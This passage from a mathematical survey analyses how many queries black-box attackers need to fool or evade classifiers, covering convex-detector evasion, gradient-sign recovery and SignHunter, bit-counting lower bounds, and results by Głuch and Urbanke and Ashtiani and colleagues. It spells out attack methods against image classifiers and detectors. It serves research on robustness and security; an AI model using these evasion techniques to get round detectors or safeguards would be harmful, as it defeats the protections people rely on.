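The ℓ1 norm is easier because its solid has only 2d corners, or 1,568 for 784 features. The ℓ∞ solid is a cube with 2^784 corners, or about 10^236, and the detector can flag every corner except one, which could be any of them. The axis search still works in the ℓ∞ norm, but it guarantees a result only for ε above d − 1, or 783 here. Nelson and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists for ε between 1 and d − 1.

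### Evasion without learning the boundary

An attacker who knew the whole boundary could compute the nearest unflagged input without further queries. Lowd and Meek attacked linear filters this way. The approach is impractical for a general convex alarm region because learning a convex set from queries takes a number of queries exponential in the dimension, according to a 2009 proof by Luis Rademacher and Navin Goyal that Nelson and colleagues cite. The axis search avoids needing exponentially many queries because it examines the boundary along at most 2d directions and leaves the rest unknown.

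Work on related learning problems shows how much harder it is to learn the complete set. *On Margin-Based Cluster Recovery* (2021) considers a learner who must sort points exactly into convex clusters by asking for labels. The lower bound on the number of queries in d dimensions is of order (1 + 1/γ)^(d/2), where γ measures how well separated the clusters are (not the margin of a classifier's scores). With γ = 1 and 784 dimensions, this is around 10^118. In *Active Learning a Convex Body in Low Dimensions* (2020), the learner must decide which of n given points lie inside an unknown convex set. When a queried point lies outside the set, the answer includes a hyperplane separating the point from the set, which is much more informative than a label. Even so, in the worst case the learner must query all n points. For example, if the points lie on a circle, a convex set can contain any subset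 of them and exclude the rest.

Nelson describes several obstacles that a real attacker would face. She can query only real messages, and there may be no message with the exact features the search needs. Her queries also surround the input she wants to send, so a defender who sees them can easily work out what it is. These obstacles could make the axis search fail in practice, but they do not weaken the lower bounds, because a bound that holds for an attacker who can query any point also holds for one with fewer choices.

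Scores can make the attacker's task much easier. If the detector returns the total that a linear filter compares with its threshold, d + 1 queries determine the filter completely, as Nelson and colleagues note in *Classifier Evasion*. With 784 features that is 785 queries. But scores do not always help, even when they slope everywhere. Take the ball with one cap sliced off, and let z be the position of an input relative to x and u the direction of the cap, as a vector of length 1. Suppose the detector returns the score

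max(‖z‖, (1 + ε) u·z) / C₂

and raises an alarm whenever the score is below 1. This is exactly the sliced ball. For any query whose direction is more than φ away from u, the first term is the larger one, so the score depends only on the query's distance from x. The attacker sees the score rise steadily whichever way she goes, and it gives her no hint of the direction in which the border is closest.

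## Reading the signs of the gradient from scores

On a trained network the scores usually do slope towards an error, so an attacker who sees them can try to find out which way the slope runs. Let L be the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's confidence in the correct class falls. The attacker can compute it from the scores. Its gradient g at the input x has one entry per coordinate, and gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as she increases coordinate i. For a small change δ,

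L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d.

An ℓ∞ budget of ρ lets her move each coordinate by up to ρ, independently of the others. The sum is therefore largest when she moves every coordinate by the full ρ, up where gᵢ is positive and down where it is negative. If g = (0.5, −2, 1) and ρ = 0.1, the best step is (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1), which raises the loss by about 0.35. The sizes of the entries affect how much the loss rises, but she needs only their signs to choose the step. With white-box access, this one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step is proportional to g, so she would need the sizes too.

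Two queries are enough to estimate the slope along any sign vector v, a list of d entries that are each +1 or −1. She queries x and a point a small distance along v:

(L(x + tv) − L(x)) / t ≈ v₁g₁ + … + v_dg_d.

In the example, the vector (+1, +1, +1) gives a slope of −0.5 and (+1, −1, +1) gives 3.5. She can reuse the query at x, so each further slope takes one query. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) points out that a smaller t makes the estimate more accurate in principle but also more sensitive to noise and limited precision.

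An attacker who measures one coordinate at a time can find the whole gradient, including the sizes of its entries, in d + 1 queries. In *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2020) asked whether finding only the signs takes fewer queries. A preprint of the same work, *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), contains the proofs and detailed results.

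### Guessing a hidden string

Suppose all the entries of g have the same size a. If H of the signs in v are wrong, each correct sign adds a to the slope and each wrong one subtracts a, so the slope is a(d − 2H). An attacker who knows a can therefore calculate H, the Hamming distance between her guess and the true signs, from the slope. Her task is a version of the board game Mastermind with two colours, in which the answer to each guess is the number of correct positions. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi analysed this game in 1963, before the board game went on sale, according to *Playing Mastermind with Many Colors* (Doerr, Doerr and colleagues, 2012).

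The lower bound comes from bit counting. There are 2^d possible sign strings, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to d, so q queries can produce at most (d + 1)^q different records. To tell all the strings apart, the attacker needs

q ≥ d / log₂(d + 1).

Vaishampayan (2012), in *Query Matrices for Retrieving Binary Vectors Based on the Hamming Distance Oracle*, gives this proof for queries fixed in advance, and the number of records is the same for adaptive queries. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d = 150,528, so each answer carries at most 17.2 bits and recovering every sign takes at least 8,752 queries.

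The query complexity that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly say their reformulation "guarantees" is a lower bound, and there may be no attack that reaches it. Fewer than d queries can be enough, though. Vaishampayan identifies five unknown signs with four queries: one guess that is all plus, and three that are plus only in positions 2 and 5, 3 and 5, or 4 and 5. A larger design of his recovers 2,500 signs with 1,275 queries. He also cites a proof that, for large d, about 3.17d/log₂ d guesses fixed in advance are enough, or roughly 27,700 for the image. Fixing the guesses in advance raises the minimum from the general 8,752 to about 15,600, because each guess is nearly always wrong in about half its positions, so the answer is fairly predictable and carries only about 9.6 bits. Adaptive guessing might need fewer queries, but when *Learning to Ask* (2025) reviewed work on the closely related problem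 of finding defective items by counting them in batches, no algorithm had used adaptivity to beat the non-adaptive bound.

### SignHunter

SignHunter, the attack that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly propose, looks for the gradient's signs without trying to compute Hamming distances. It starts from an arbitrary sign vector and flips all the signs, then each half in turn, then each quarter, and so on down to single coordinates, undoing any flip that lowers the loss. It stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake.

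A full pass takes 2d − 1 flips if d is a power of two, and up to about twice as many otherwise. By then the algorithm has tested every coordinate separately, so it has found all the signs and can do at least as well as the fast gradient sign method. But d + 1 queries are enough to find the whole gradient, so SignHunter is a poor way to recover every sign. It saves queries only when the attack succeeds early. In Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's example, where the gradient's entries are equal in size and the starting vector happens to be right on one half and wrong on the other, three queries find all the signs. With a random start, the errors are scattered throughout the vector, so flipping large blocks corrects few of them.

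The guarantee also assumes that the difference in loss is a good estimate of the slope. In the experiments, t equals the entire perturbation budget, which is 0.3 for MNIST on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loss may not be close to linear over that distance. The practical advantage of using the full budget is that every query is also a candidate adversarial example.

In early 2019, these were the best published results for attacks with access only to the loss. The tests used 1,000 images per dataset, networks with no special defence, and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The averages cover only successful attacks.

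| Dataset | d | ℓ∞ budget | Failed | Average queries | Bound for all signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 0% | 12 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 12/255 | 7% | 121 | 265 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 0.05 | 2% | 579 | 14,873 |

On all three datasets the average is below the bound for recovering every sign, and on ImageNet it is about 25 times lower. The bound limits how quickly an attacker can learn the signs, but she can fool a network while most of them are still unknown. After 12 flips on MNIST, SignHunter has tested the whole image, its halves, its quarters and five of its eighths. If the pixels are listed row by row, the successful perturbation consists of at most eight horizontal bands, each uniformly lightened or darkened.

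SignHunter did less well against its competitors under ℓ2 budgets, where changing every pixel by the same amount uses the budget inefficiently. On ImageNet it failed on 23 percent of images, compared with 11 percent for the attack from *Prior Convictions*. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also report that, over all six settings combined, the best competitor in each setting failed 3.8 times as often as SignHunter. More than half of those competitors' failures were on MNIST, and without MNIST the ratio is about 1.8.

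SignHunter also came close to matching white-box attacks on two public challenge networks trained to resist adversarial examples. With up to 5,000 queries per image, it reduced accuracy to 91.47 percent on MNIST and 47.16 percent on CIFAR-10. The best white-box attacks at the time reduced it to 88.56 and 44.71 percent.

### When some of the signs are enough

An attacker may succeed even with many of the signs wrong. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry set a random 20 percent of the signs to their true values on ImageNet images and chose the rest by coin flips, so about 60 percent were correct. A single step of 0.05 in the resulting direction fooled the network on more than 60 percent of images.

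Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly do not derive a lower bound for partial recovery, but bit counting gives one. Suppose the signs are independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, and the attacker must output a string with at least 60 percent of them correct. The number of strings that differ from her output in at most 40 percent of positions is no more than 2^(d·h(0.4)), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy, and h(0.4) is about 0.971. After q Hamming-distance answers she has at most (d + 1)^q possible outputs, so her chance of success is at most

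(d + 1)^q / 2^(d(1 − h(0.4))).

She therefore needs about d(1 − h(0.4)) bits. For d = 150,528 that is 4,373 bits, or about 254 queries at 17.2 bits each. The threshold is sharp: with 250 queries her chance of success is already below 1 in 10^21. Other targets give:

| Signs correct | Share of the best first-order gain | Bits needed | Queries, at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 1,088 | 63 |
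| 60% | 20% | 4,373 | 254 |
| 75% | 50% | 28,408 | 1,652 |
| 90% | 80% | 79,931 | 4,647 |
| 100% | 100% | 150,528 | 8,752 |

The second column assumes that the gradient's entries are equal in size, so each wrong sign cancels one correct sign. The reduction in queries depends on allowing a fixed share of wrong signs. If that share instead shrinks towards zero as d grows, the number of queries is asymptotically the same as for exact recovery, according to a result for pooled counts in *Phase Transitions in the Pooled Data Problem* (2017).

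Every attack may need far more than 254 queries, since that figure assumes that all d + 1 answers are equally likely. If the attacker fixes her queries in advance, each answer gives her 9.6 bits, and she needs at least about 453 queries. Simple methods need many more. If she divides the coordinates into blocks of 15 and keeps each flip that raises the loss, she gets about 60.5 percent of the signs right after some 10,000 queries.

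The signs of a real gradient are correlated, which helps the attacker. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, and that the gradient changes little from one step of an attack to the next. By using both facts, their attack cut the average number of queries on ImageNet from 1,735 to 1,117 and the failure rate from 22.2 to 4.6 percent. If, for example, every 8 by 8 tile in each colour channel of the 224 by 224 image had a single sign, only 2,352 signs would be unknown, and the bound for recovering all of them would fall from 8,752 queries to 210.

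### Entries of different sizes

When the gradient's entries differ in size, the slope no longer determines the Hamming distance between the guessed signs and the true ones. Suppose the sizes are 3, 1, 1 and 1. A guess with only the first sign wrong has slope −3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, and a guess with only the other three wrong has slope 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the attacker can't tell from the slope whether one sign is wrong or three.

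Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried to get around this by measuring a sample of the entries and using their average size to convert slopes into distances. In toy problems, the resulting distance could be off by as much as half the number of coordinates. They then used these distances in an existing search method on a problem with 80 signs. When all the entries had the same size, the method found all the signs after 22 queries, 21 of which measured the sample. With two different sizes, it stopped after 51 queries with four signs wrong. SignHunter avoids the conversion because it only compares losses.

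The lower bound can also fail when the gradient's entries differ in size. If the attacker knows that the sizes are 1, 2 and 4, every combination of signs gives a different slope. A slope of 5, for example, can only be 4 + 2 − 1. This also works on entries of equal size if she moves the first coordinate by t, the next by 2t, the next by 4t and so on. If the loss is exactly linear and she knows the entry size, she can then work out all the signs from the change in one exact score. The bound of d/log₂(d + 1) therefore applies only to queries that move every coordinate by the same amount, on a gradient whose entries are all the same size.

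### How many bits a score carries

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can recover a hidden list of yes/no labels of any length from a single loss score, if the score has unlimited precision. This is possible because an exact real number can encode any amount of information. The attacker submits predictions for the labels and receives one overall loss. She chooses the predictions so that each label corresponds to a different prime number, and she can then work out the product of the primes whose labels are yes from the loss. With the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, a product of 165 = 3 × 5 × 11 means that the second, third and fifth labels are yes.

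On a real computer, limited numerical precision restricts how many labels can be recovered from one score. Using standard 64-bit numbers, Aggarwal and colleagues could reliably recover ten labels from one score, but never a full list of more than 47. With one query for every five labels, they recovered all 25,000 labels of a set of film reviews.

Rounding restores a lower bound for the gradient signs as well. If each query returns b bits, q queries can produce at most 2^(bq) different sequences of answers, so exact recovery of d random signs takes at least d/b queries. This bound holds for adaptive queries with steps of any size, whether or not the attacker knows the sizes of the gradient's entries. For d = 150,528, the minimum is 18,816 queries with 8-bit scores and 4,704 with 32-bit scores. Getting 60 percent of the signs right takes at least 547 and 137 queries respectively. But b has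 to include everything the classifier returns. If it returns 8-bit scores for 1,000 classes, each answer has up to 8,000 bits, and the bound for recovering all the signs drops to 19 queries.

Rounding can hurt an attacker more than this count suggests, since a small step may change the loss by less than the rounding unit and return no information. She can take a larger step, but the loss may then no longer be close to linear. Random noise in the answers can be worse. For pooled counts, *Quantitative Group Testing and Pooled Data in the Linear Regime* (2024) reports that exact recovery takes on the order of d/log d queries without noise but at least on the order of d log d in a noisy case, so measuring the counts in batches no longer gets the number of queries below d.

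## A bound from the attacker's uncertainty about the decision boundary

Głuch and Urbanke study classifiers produced by ordinary training, whereas in the earlier sections a designer hid the errors to make the search hard. Here the attacker's uncertainty comes only from the random training sample and any random bits the algorithm used. The less she can predict about the classifier's errors, the more queries she needs. But the theorem that derives a lower bound from the classifier's accuracy gives only about 5 queries for an error rate of 1 percent, and about 64 for an error rate of 10^−20.

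### One rule for every input

The tasks have two classes, the attacker has label access, and the budget ρ is measured in the ℓ2 norm. As before, she makes all her queries first and then commits to one rule for moving every input. The white-box error is the share of inputs that have an error within distance ρ, and the rule succeeds if it moves at least half that share into the error region. The query complexity of a learning algorithm is the smallest number of queries q with which some attacker succeeds with probability at least 0.99 over the random training sample. A general version allows thresholds other than one half and 0.99 and lets the learning algorithm use random bits.

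The preprint compares the classifier's answer at the moved input with the true class of the original input. The version that Głuch and Urbanke published in 2021 uses the true class of the moved input instead. The published version fits the proofs better because the proofs count the inputs that a rule moves into the error region.

Success is relative to what a white-box attacker could do, so a low query complexity can mean that the classifier is perfectly robust. If a classifier has no errors within the budget, half the white-box error is zero, so an attacker who does nothing succeeds and the query complexity is zero.

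As an example, suppose that all inputs have the same true class and lie in a region so small that the attacker's budget allows moving any input to any point in it. The region is divided into 1,024 equally likely cells, and the trained classifier is always wrong on exactly one, which is equally likely to be any of them. The ordinary error is 1/1,024, but the white-box error is 100 percent, because an attacker who knows the cell can move every input into it. A rule works against a classifier if it achieves at least half the white-box error. Sending all inputs to one cell therefore works against one classifier, and sending half to cell 1 and half to cell 2 works against two, which is the most any rule can achieve.

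### Counting the rules an attacker needs

Theorem 1 of Głuch and Urbanke depends on a single number. For each rule, take the probability that it succeeds against a newly trained classifier, and let P* be the highest such probability that any rule can reach. If the attacker must succeed with probability at least 1 − κ, she needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P*) queries.

The proof uses the tree of queries from the bit-counting argument, with a finished rule at each leaf. The training sample and the random bits determine the classifier, which determines the answers and therefore the leaf reached. For any given leaf, the probability that training leads to it and that its rule succeeds is at most P*, because no rule succeeds with higher probability. The tree has at most 2^q leaves, so the attacker's probability of success is at most 2^q × P*. Requiring this bound to be at least 1 − κ and solving for q gives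 the theorem.

P* is also the success probability of the best attacker who makes no queries, so each query can at most double her chance. In the example with 1,024 cells, P* is 2/1,024, and a 99 percent chance of success requires at least log₂(0.99 × 512) ≈ 8.99 queries, so she needs at least nine.

Głuch and Urbanke prove a slightly stronger result with a slightly longer argument. They consider only the successful attacks and the leaf each one reaches. No leaf accounts for more than P*/(1 − κ) of these attacks, so the entropy of the leaf is at least log₂((1 − κ)/P*) bits, and finding the leaf takes at least that many yes/no questions on average. An attacker therefore cannot bring the average length of her successful attacks below the bound by sometimes stopping early.

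### What counts as a high-entropy boundary

Głuch and Urbanke offer the rule of thumb "The higher the entropy of decision boundary the better". The boundary is random to the attacker because she doesn't know the training sample or the random bits. If she knew both, P* would be 1 and the bound would be zero. If a company trained a model on a public dataset with a published method, only her uncertainty about the random bits would protect the model.

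However, Theorem 1 depends on how many different rules the attacker needs, which is not quite the same as the entropy of the boundary. Suppose training shifts a million small details of the boundary at random, but every resulting classifier is also wrong on the same cell. Describing the boundary takes a million bits, but one rule fools every classifier, so the attacker needs no queries. Details of the boundary that do not change the best attack add nothing to the number of rules she needs.

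The theorem's bound can also be too low, because it depends only on the most successful rule. In the earlier example of 1,024 boundaries, one has probability one half and the others are equally likely. Suppose that no rule works against more than one of them. Then P* is one half, and the theorem gives a lower bound of only one query for 99 percent success. But to succeed that often, the attacker needs rules for at least 1,004 of the boundaries, and a tree with 1,004 leaves is at least ten queries deep.

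### From accuracy to queries

Calculating P* for a real learning algorithm is difficult, since it involves every possible rule and every possible training sample. Theorem 4 replaces it with quantities that are easier to interpret. Let δ be an error rate, η a white-box error and C a positive constant. The theorem has three conditions:

1. At every point within ρ of a possible input, the probability that training produces a classifier that is wrong there is at most Cδ.
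2. With probability at least 0.99, the white-box error is at least η.
3. With probability at least 0.99, the ordinary error is at most δ.

The query complexity is then at least

log₂(η/(3Cδ)).

The proof starts with an arbitrary fixed rule. By the first condition, each input that the rule moves lands on an error with probability at most Cδ, so on average the rule moves at most a fraction Cδ of all inputs into the error region. To succeed when the white-box error is at least η, it must move at least a fraction η/2 there. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average, shows that this happens with probability at most 2Cδ/η. If an attacker succeeds 99 percent of the time, then at least 98 percent of the time the attacker succeeds and the second condition's event holds. Counting leaves as before gives 0.98 ≤ 2^q × 2Cδ/η, so q is at least log₂(0.49η/(Cδ)).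 This is slightly better than the stated bound because the published proof rounds more loosely.

This calculation doesn't use the third condition, which only connects δ to the error rate measured on test data. The result depends almost entirely on the first condition, which is a much stronger requirement than accuracy because it must hold at every point the attacker could move an input to.

With C = 1 the theorem gives these bounds:

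| Ordinary error δ | White-box error η | log₂(η/(3δ)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 1 | 5.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 8.4 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 18.3 |
| 10^−20 | 1/2 | 63.9 |

Queries come in whole numbers, so the last row means at least 64 queries and the 1 percent row means at least 6. The last row's figures are estimates for a small network on an artificial task with 500 dimensions. Nobody could confirm that row's error rate by testing, because it would take about 10^20 test inputs to see the first mistake.

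Głuch and Urbanke present the theorem as an answer to the worry that accuracy and robustness conflict. They argue that better accuracy brings better security against attackers with few queries. It does, but the guaranteed number of queries grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Cutting the error rate to a tenth adds only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, queries. A guarantee of 1,000 queries would require an error rate of about 3 × 10^−302.

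Because the bound is logarithmic, it also barely depends on the attacker's exact goal. It falls by about 2.3 queries if she accepts a tenth of the white-box error instead of half, and by about one if she accepts succeeding half the time. More informative answers lower the bound much more. If the model returns a 32-bit score instead of a label, each query has 2^32 possible answers, and the bound of 64 queries drops to two.

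### When the first condition fails

The bound is useful only if C is small. With an error rate of 1 percent, raising C from 1 to 10 lowers the bound from 5.1 queries to 1.7, and at C = 34 the bound is trivial. Głuch and Urbanke assume without proof that C is small for the network in the last row, on the grounds that this is consistent with experiments.

The assumption is unlikely to hold in at least two situations. The first is when the perturbation budget is large enough to reach the true border between the classes. The learned border usually falls slightly to one side of the true one, depending on the training sample, so a point on the true border may be misclassified about half the time. Then Cδ is about one half and the theorem gives no bound, however accurate the classifier is on ordinary inputs.

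The other is an algorithm that tends to make the same mistakes whichever sample it receives. The attacker could then train a surrogate on her own data, find its errors and use them against the target without any queries. The first condition would fail at those points. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that every learnable classification task has either an attack that transfers to all defenders or a defence against all attackers, provided that the winning side has roughly the square of the other side's computing resources.

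### Why the guarantee is logarithmic

Theorem 1 allows every answer to be as unpredictable as a coin toss. Under the first condition of Theorem 4, answers near the data are far more predictable, because the attacker knows the true class of every point and any query within ρ of a possible input returns that class with probability at least 1 − Cδ. At Cδ = 1 percent, such an answer carries at most 0.08 bits.

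Głuch and Urbanke do not use this, but it gives a much higher bound for an attacker whose queries all stay within ρ of the data. As long as every answer is the true class, she follows a fixed sequence of queries and ends with a fixed rule. The chance that any of q answers differs from the true class is at most qCδ. If none does, her fixed rule moves at least η/2 of the inputs into the error region with probability at most 2Cδ/η. For a 99 percent chance of success she therefore needs

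q ≥ 0.98/(Cδ) − 2/η.

With an error rate of 1 percent and a white-box error of 1, this is 96 queries instead of about 5. With an error rate of 10^−20 and a white-box error of 1/2, it is about 10^20 instead of 64. In the example with 1,024 cells, it is 1,002 instead of 9.

This argument does not cover an attacker who can query points far from the data, because the first condition does not apply there. Suppose the classifier with 1,024 cells also has nine distant points whose labels encode, in binary, which of 512 pairs of cells contains the wrong one. No ordinary input is near these points, so their labels do not affect the ordinary error or the white-box error. The attacker reads the nine labels and sends half the inputs to each cell of the pair. Nine queries are therefore enough. This equals the lower bound from Theorem 4, rounded up, so the three conditions alone cannot give a much better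 bound.

Training can unintentionally produce a classifier whose labels far from the data help an attacker find adversarial examples. If the boundary between the classes is a straight line, its position far from the data reveals its position near the data. A linear classifier therefore gives the attacker many informative queries, even when it classifies almost all ordinary inputs correctly.

### An attacker who must find every adversarial example

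Ashtiani and colleagues also count queries with label access, but do not use a distribution over classifiers. Their perfect attacker must find an adversarial example for every one of her n inputs that has one, whatever the inputs are and whichever classifier from a known family she faces. Here, an adversarial example for x is an input within the budget that the classifier labels differently from x, and the attacker must not return anything else.

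Ashtiani and colleagues regard an attacker as efficient if the number of queries she makes grows at most linearly with n. They also distinguish a proper attacker, who queries only points within the budget of one of her n inputs, and a non-adaptive one, who chooses all her queries before seeing any answers. Głuch and Urbanke place neither restriction on their attacker, and the number of queries she makes does not depend on n.

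The number of queries a perfect attacker needs depends strongly on the norm, even when the decision boundary is a straight line in the plane. With an ℓ1 budget, the points within reach of x form a diamond. If a straight boundary crosses the diamond, it separates at least one corner from another. The attacker can therefore learn whether x has an adversarial example by querying the four corners, and a fifth query, at x itself, shows which corners are adversarial. This attacker is perfect, proper, efficient and non-adaptive, and uses 5n queries.

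A certifier who wants to know the share of inputs on which a classifier is wrong or can be fooled can use the same five queries on each input. By a standard concentration inequality, 738 random inputs are enough to estimate this share to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, which takes 3,690 queries.

With an ℓ2 budget the diamond becomes a disc, and no finite number of queries is enough. The proof of Ashtiani and colleagues covers certifiers that make no random choices. Place x at the origin, let the budget be 1, and describe each line by the numbers a and b in its equation, ax + by + 1 = 0. Each line becomes a point (a, b) in a second plane, and the line misses the disc around x exactly when (a, b) lies inside that plane's unit circle. Each query cuts the second plane along a straight line, and the answer shows which side the hidden point is on. After any number of cuts,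 the answers can still leave a piece that contains part of the circle. The hidden point could be just inside the circle or just outside it, so one line that fits all the answers misses the disc and another crosses it.

A deterministic attacker who never fails is in the same position, since her output would determine the answer to the question. But the two lines differ only in whether the border cuts off a tiny sliver of the disc. An attacker who is allowed to fail on inputs like this one would only need to locate the border approximately.

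Ashtiani and colleagues remove this difficulty by adding a tolerance. If an input's nearest adversarial example lies between distance 1 and distance 1 + γ, the certifier may label the input either safe or vulnerable. It then needs to query only the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1 + γ, and the number of corners grows like 1/√γ. A tolerance of 1 percent requires 23 corners, and a tolerance of 0.01 percent requires 223.

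This works well in the plane, but not in high dimensions. A solid that fits between two balls must have a corner near every direction, so the cap count for convex alarm regions applies. With 784 features and a tolerance of 10 percent, the solid needs more than 10^297 corners. An attacker who may query outside the ball can avoid this, because locating a flat border from further away takes only roughly one binary search per feature.

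Tolerance does not help with every family. The family of classifiers that each return 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else still requires infinitely many queries.

### Witness sets and robust learning

The corners of the diamond form what Ashtiani and colleagues call a witness set, a set of points whose labels always determine whether x has an adversarial example. A finite witness set exists if the region within the budget has finitely many smallest pieces that can be labeled differently from the rest of the region. The diamond has four such pieces, because a straight border can cut off any one corner alone, while the disc has infinitely many, because the border can touch the circle at any point.

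If a perfect, non-adaptive attacker needs f(n) queries, then witness sets of size f(n) exist, because her queries reveal whether each input has an adversarial example. The size of the smallest witness set is therefore a lower bound on the number of queries such an attacker needs. This bound is four queries per input for the diamond and infinite for the disc. But a witness set can be easier to find than an attack, because it shows only that an adversarial example exists and need not contain one.

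The main theorem of Ashtiani and colleagues relates the number of queries an attack needs to the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier. It uses the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. This is three for straight borders in the plane. Suppose that some classifier in the family is right on the data and everywhere within the attacker's budget of it. If the family has a perfect, proper and efficient attacker and satisfies a technical condition on compression, then a learner can find a classifier with robust error at most ε from about t log² t examples, where t is the VC dimension divided by ε².

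The proof compresses the training data. It starts with m training inputs and a classifier h from the family, runs the attacker against h on every input, and adds her queries and the answers to the data. Because the attacker is efficient, the data grows by only a constant factor. Any other classifier in the family that agrees with h on this larger set would have given the attacker the same answers, so she would have returned the same adversarial examples. Since she is perfect, the two classifiers must be vulnerable on exactly the same training inputs. This reverses the consistent-classifiers argument by showing that if a perfect attack succeeds, the classifiers still consistent with the answers agree on what the attacker had to find.

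The learner can therefore treat robustness as ordinary agreement on the larger set. Under the compression condition, a small number of labelled points, growing only with the logarithm of m, is enough to reconstruct a classifier from the family that agrees with all the rest. Some of these points may be the attacker's queries instead of training inputs. Since the attacker is proper, each query lies within the budget of a training input and can be stored as that input plus a few bits that identify the query. A classifier that can be reconstructed from so few examples must do well on new data.

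Ashtiani and colleagues emphasise the contrapositive, that if robust learning is hard, finding adversarial examples is hard too. They suggest that the difficulty of robust learning may then matter less in practice, because the attacks that remain possible would need too many queries. But the theorem rules out only attackers who are perfect, proper and efficient at once. It does not rule out an attacker who misses one input in a hundred, one who queries points outside the budget, or one who needs n² queries.

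It is also difficult to find families to which the contrapositive applies. In 2020, the general method for robust learning could need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. According to *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025), the same is still true of the best known methods. This is only an upper bound, and someone may find a better method. The same paper proves that if some tolerance is allowed in the size of the budget, a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension is enough for every family. Robust learning is therefore not hard in that setting, and the contrapositive gives no protection.

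A learner can also use a perfect attacker directly, as in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021). The learner there does not know which changes to an input are allowed, but it can call on an attacker that always finds an adversarial example if there is one. The number of training examples is at most proportional to the Littlestone dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts labels one at a time. The number of calls to the attacker is at most proportional to the square of that dimension.

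The connection between attacking and learning holds in only one direction. The classifiers that return 1 at a single point, for example, are easy to learn but hard to attack. If one of them is correct on the data and everywhere within the budget around it, practically all the data must have the label 0, so a learner can answer 0 everywhere without seeing any examples. A perfect attacker against the same family would need infinitely many queries.

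## Nearest neighbours, quadratic networks and a randomised defence

The accuracy bound has to cover every learning algorithm that meets its conditions, which is one reason it guarantees so few queries. For particular algorithms, Głuch and Urbanke directly estimate P*, the success probability of the best fixed rule. Guaranteeing a number of queries proportional to m requires P* to shrink exponentially as m grows. They prove that P* shrinks this fast for a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose errors in different places are nearly independent, and for a simplified model of a neural network, whose errors can lie in any direction. They also describe a defence that adds randomness.

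### Nearest neighbours on two line segments

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training points and gives each input the class of the closest one. Głuch and Urbanke designed a task in which the inputs lie on two parallel line segments in the plane, one for each class. The segments are m long and a distance s apart. The classifier stores about 2m random training points, or one per unit of length on average. The perturbation budget is s/10 in the ℓ2 norm.

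The classifier makes errors where the training points on one segment leave a long gap by chance. An input in the middle of a gap longer than 2s is more than s away from every stored point of its own class, and a stored point of the other class may lie almost directly opposite. If the attacker moves the input s/10 straight towards the other segment, a gap of about 1.79s is enough for an error.

The gaps between random points have roughly exponential lengths, so long ones are rare. At s = 3, the classifier is wrong on about e^−6 of inputs, or 0.25 percent. Moving every input straight across raises this to e^−5.37, or 0.47 percent. (These figures treat the opposite segment as densely covered with training points.)

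Whether the classifier misclassifies a point depends only on the training points nearby. A query there gives the attacker no information about regions farther away, so the attacker has to query each region separately.

The proof compares a fixed rule with a white-box attacker. The fixed rule assigns each input a direction without using the locations of the gaps, and the best such direction is straight across. The white-box attacker can also move inputs sideways towards the middle of a gap, so she fools more of them. The total fooled in each case is a sum of many nearly independent contributions, so for large m it is unlikely to be far from its average. The chance that a fixed rule comes close to the white-box attacker therefore falls exponentially with m, which gives a lower bound of order m queries.

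However, this theorem requires the attacker to reach a share 1 − λ of the white-box error, where λ depends on s, instead of the usual half. At s = 3 the white-box attacker fools only about 0.57 percent of inputs, so moving every input straight across already achieves about 80 percent of the white-box error. An attacker who needs only half of that error doesn't have to make any queries.

The constant in front of m is also small. With 20,000 training points and s = 3, there are about 93 gaps long enough to attack. If there were none, the white-box error would be zero and every rule would succeed trivially. This happens with probability about e^−93, so P* is at least about e^−93, and the entropy bound cannot guarantee more than about 135 queries. The published proof guarantees much less, because its estimates hold only when s is about 30 or more. At that separation, even a white-box attacker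 can fool only about one input in 10^23. More careful estimates would probably extend the result to smaller s.

### The same data with a straight border

A linear classifier trained on the same two segments is much easier to map because its border is a straight line, and two points determine a line. The attacker can find these points with two binary searches across the space between the segments, one near the left end and one near the right. Locating each crossing to within s/1,000 takes about 10 queries, so she needs about 20 in total, regardless of the number of training points.

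Głuch and Urbanke also consider a support vector machine, which places the line as far as possible from both classes. With enough training points the line runs almost exactly halfway between the segments. A budget of s/10 is then too small to reach any error, so the query complexity is zero.

### A cost shared between many inputs

An attacker can find all the long gaps in the nearest-neighbour classifier by querying a fine grid around both segments, which also takes a number of queries proportional to m. The number of queries needed to reach nearly the full white-box error therefore grows in proportion to m. But she only has to make these queries once. If she makes 200,000 queries and then attacks ten million inputs, she has used 0.02 queries per input. If she wants to attack a single input, she only has to search the disc of radius s/10 around it, and the number of queries this takes does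 not grow with m.

Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that nearest-neighbour classifiers behave similarly in higher dimensions. These classifiers can need a number of training points exponential in d log d, which would make a bound of order m enormous, but nobody could collect that many training images.

### Concentric spheres

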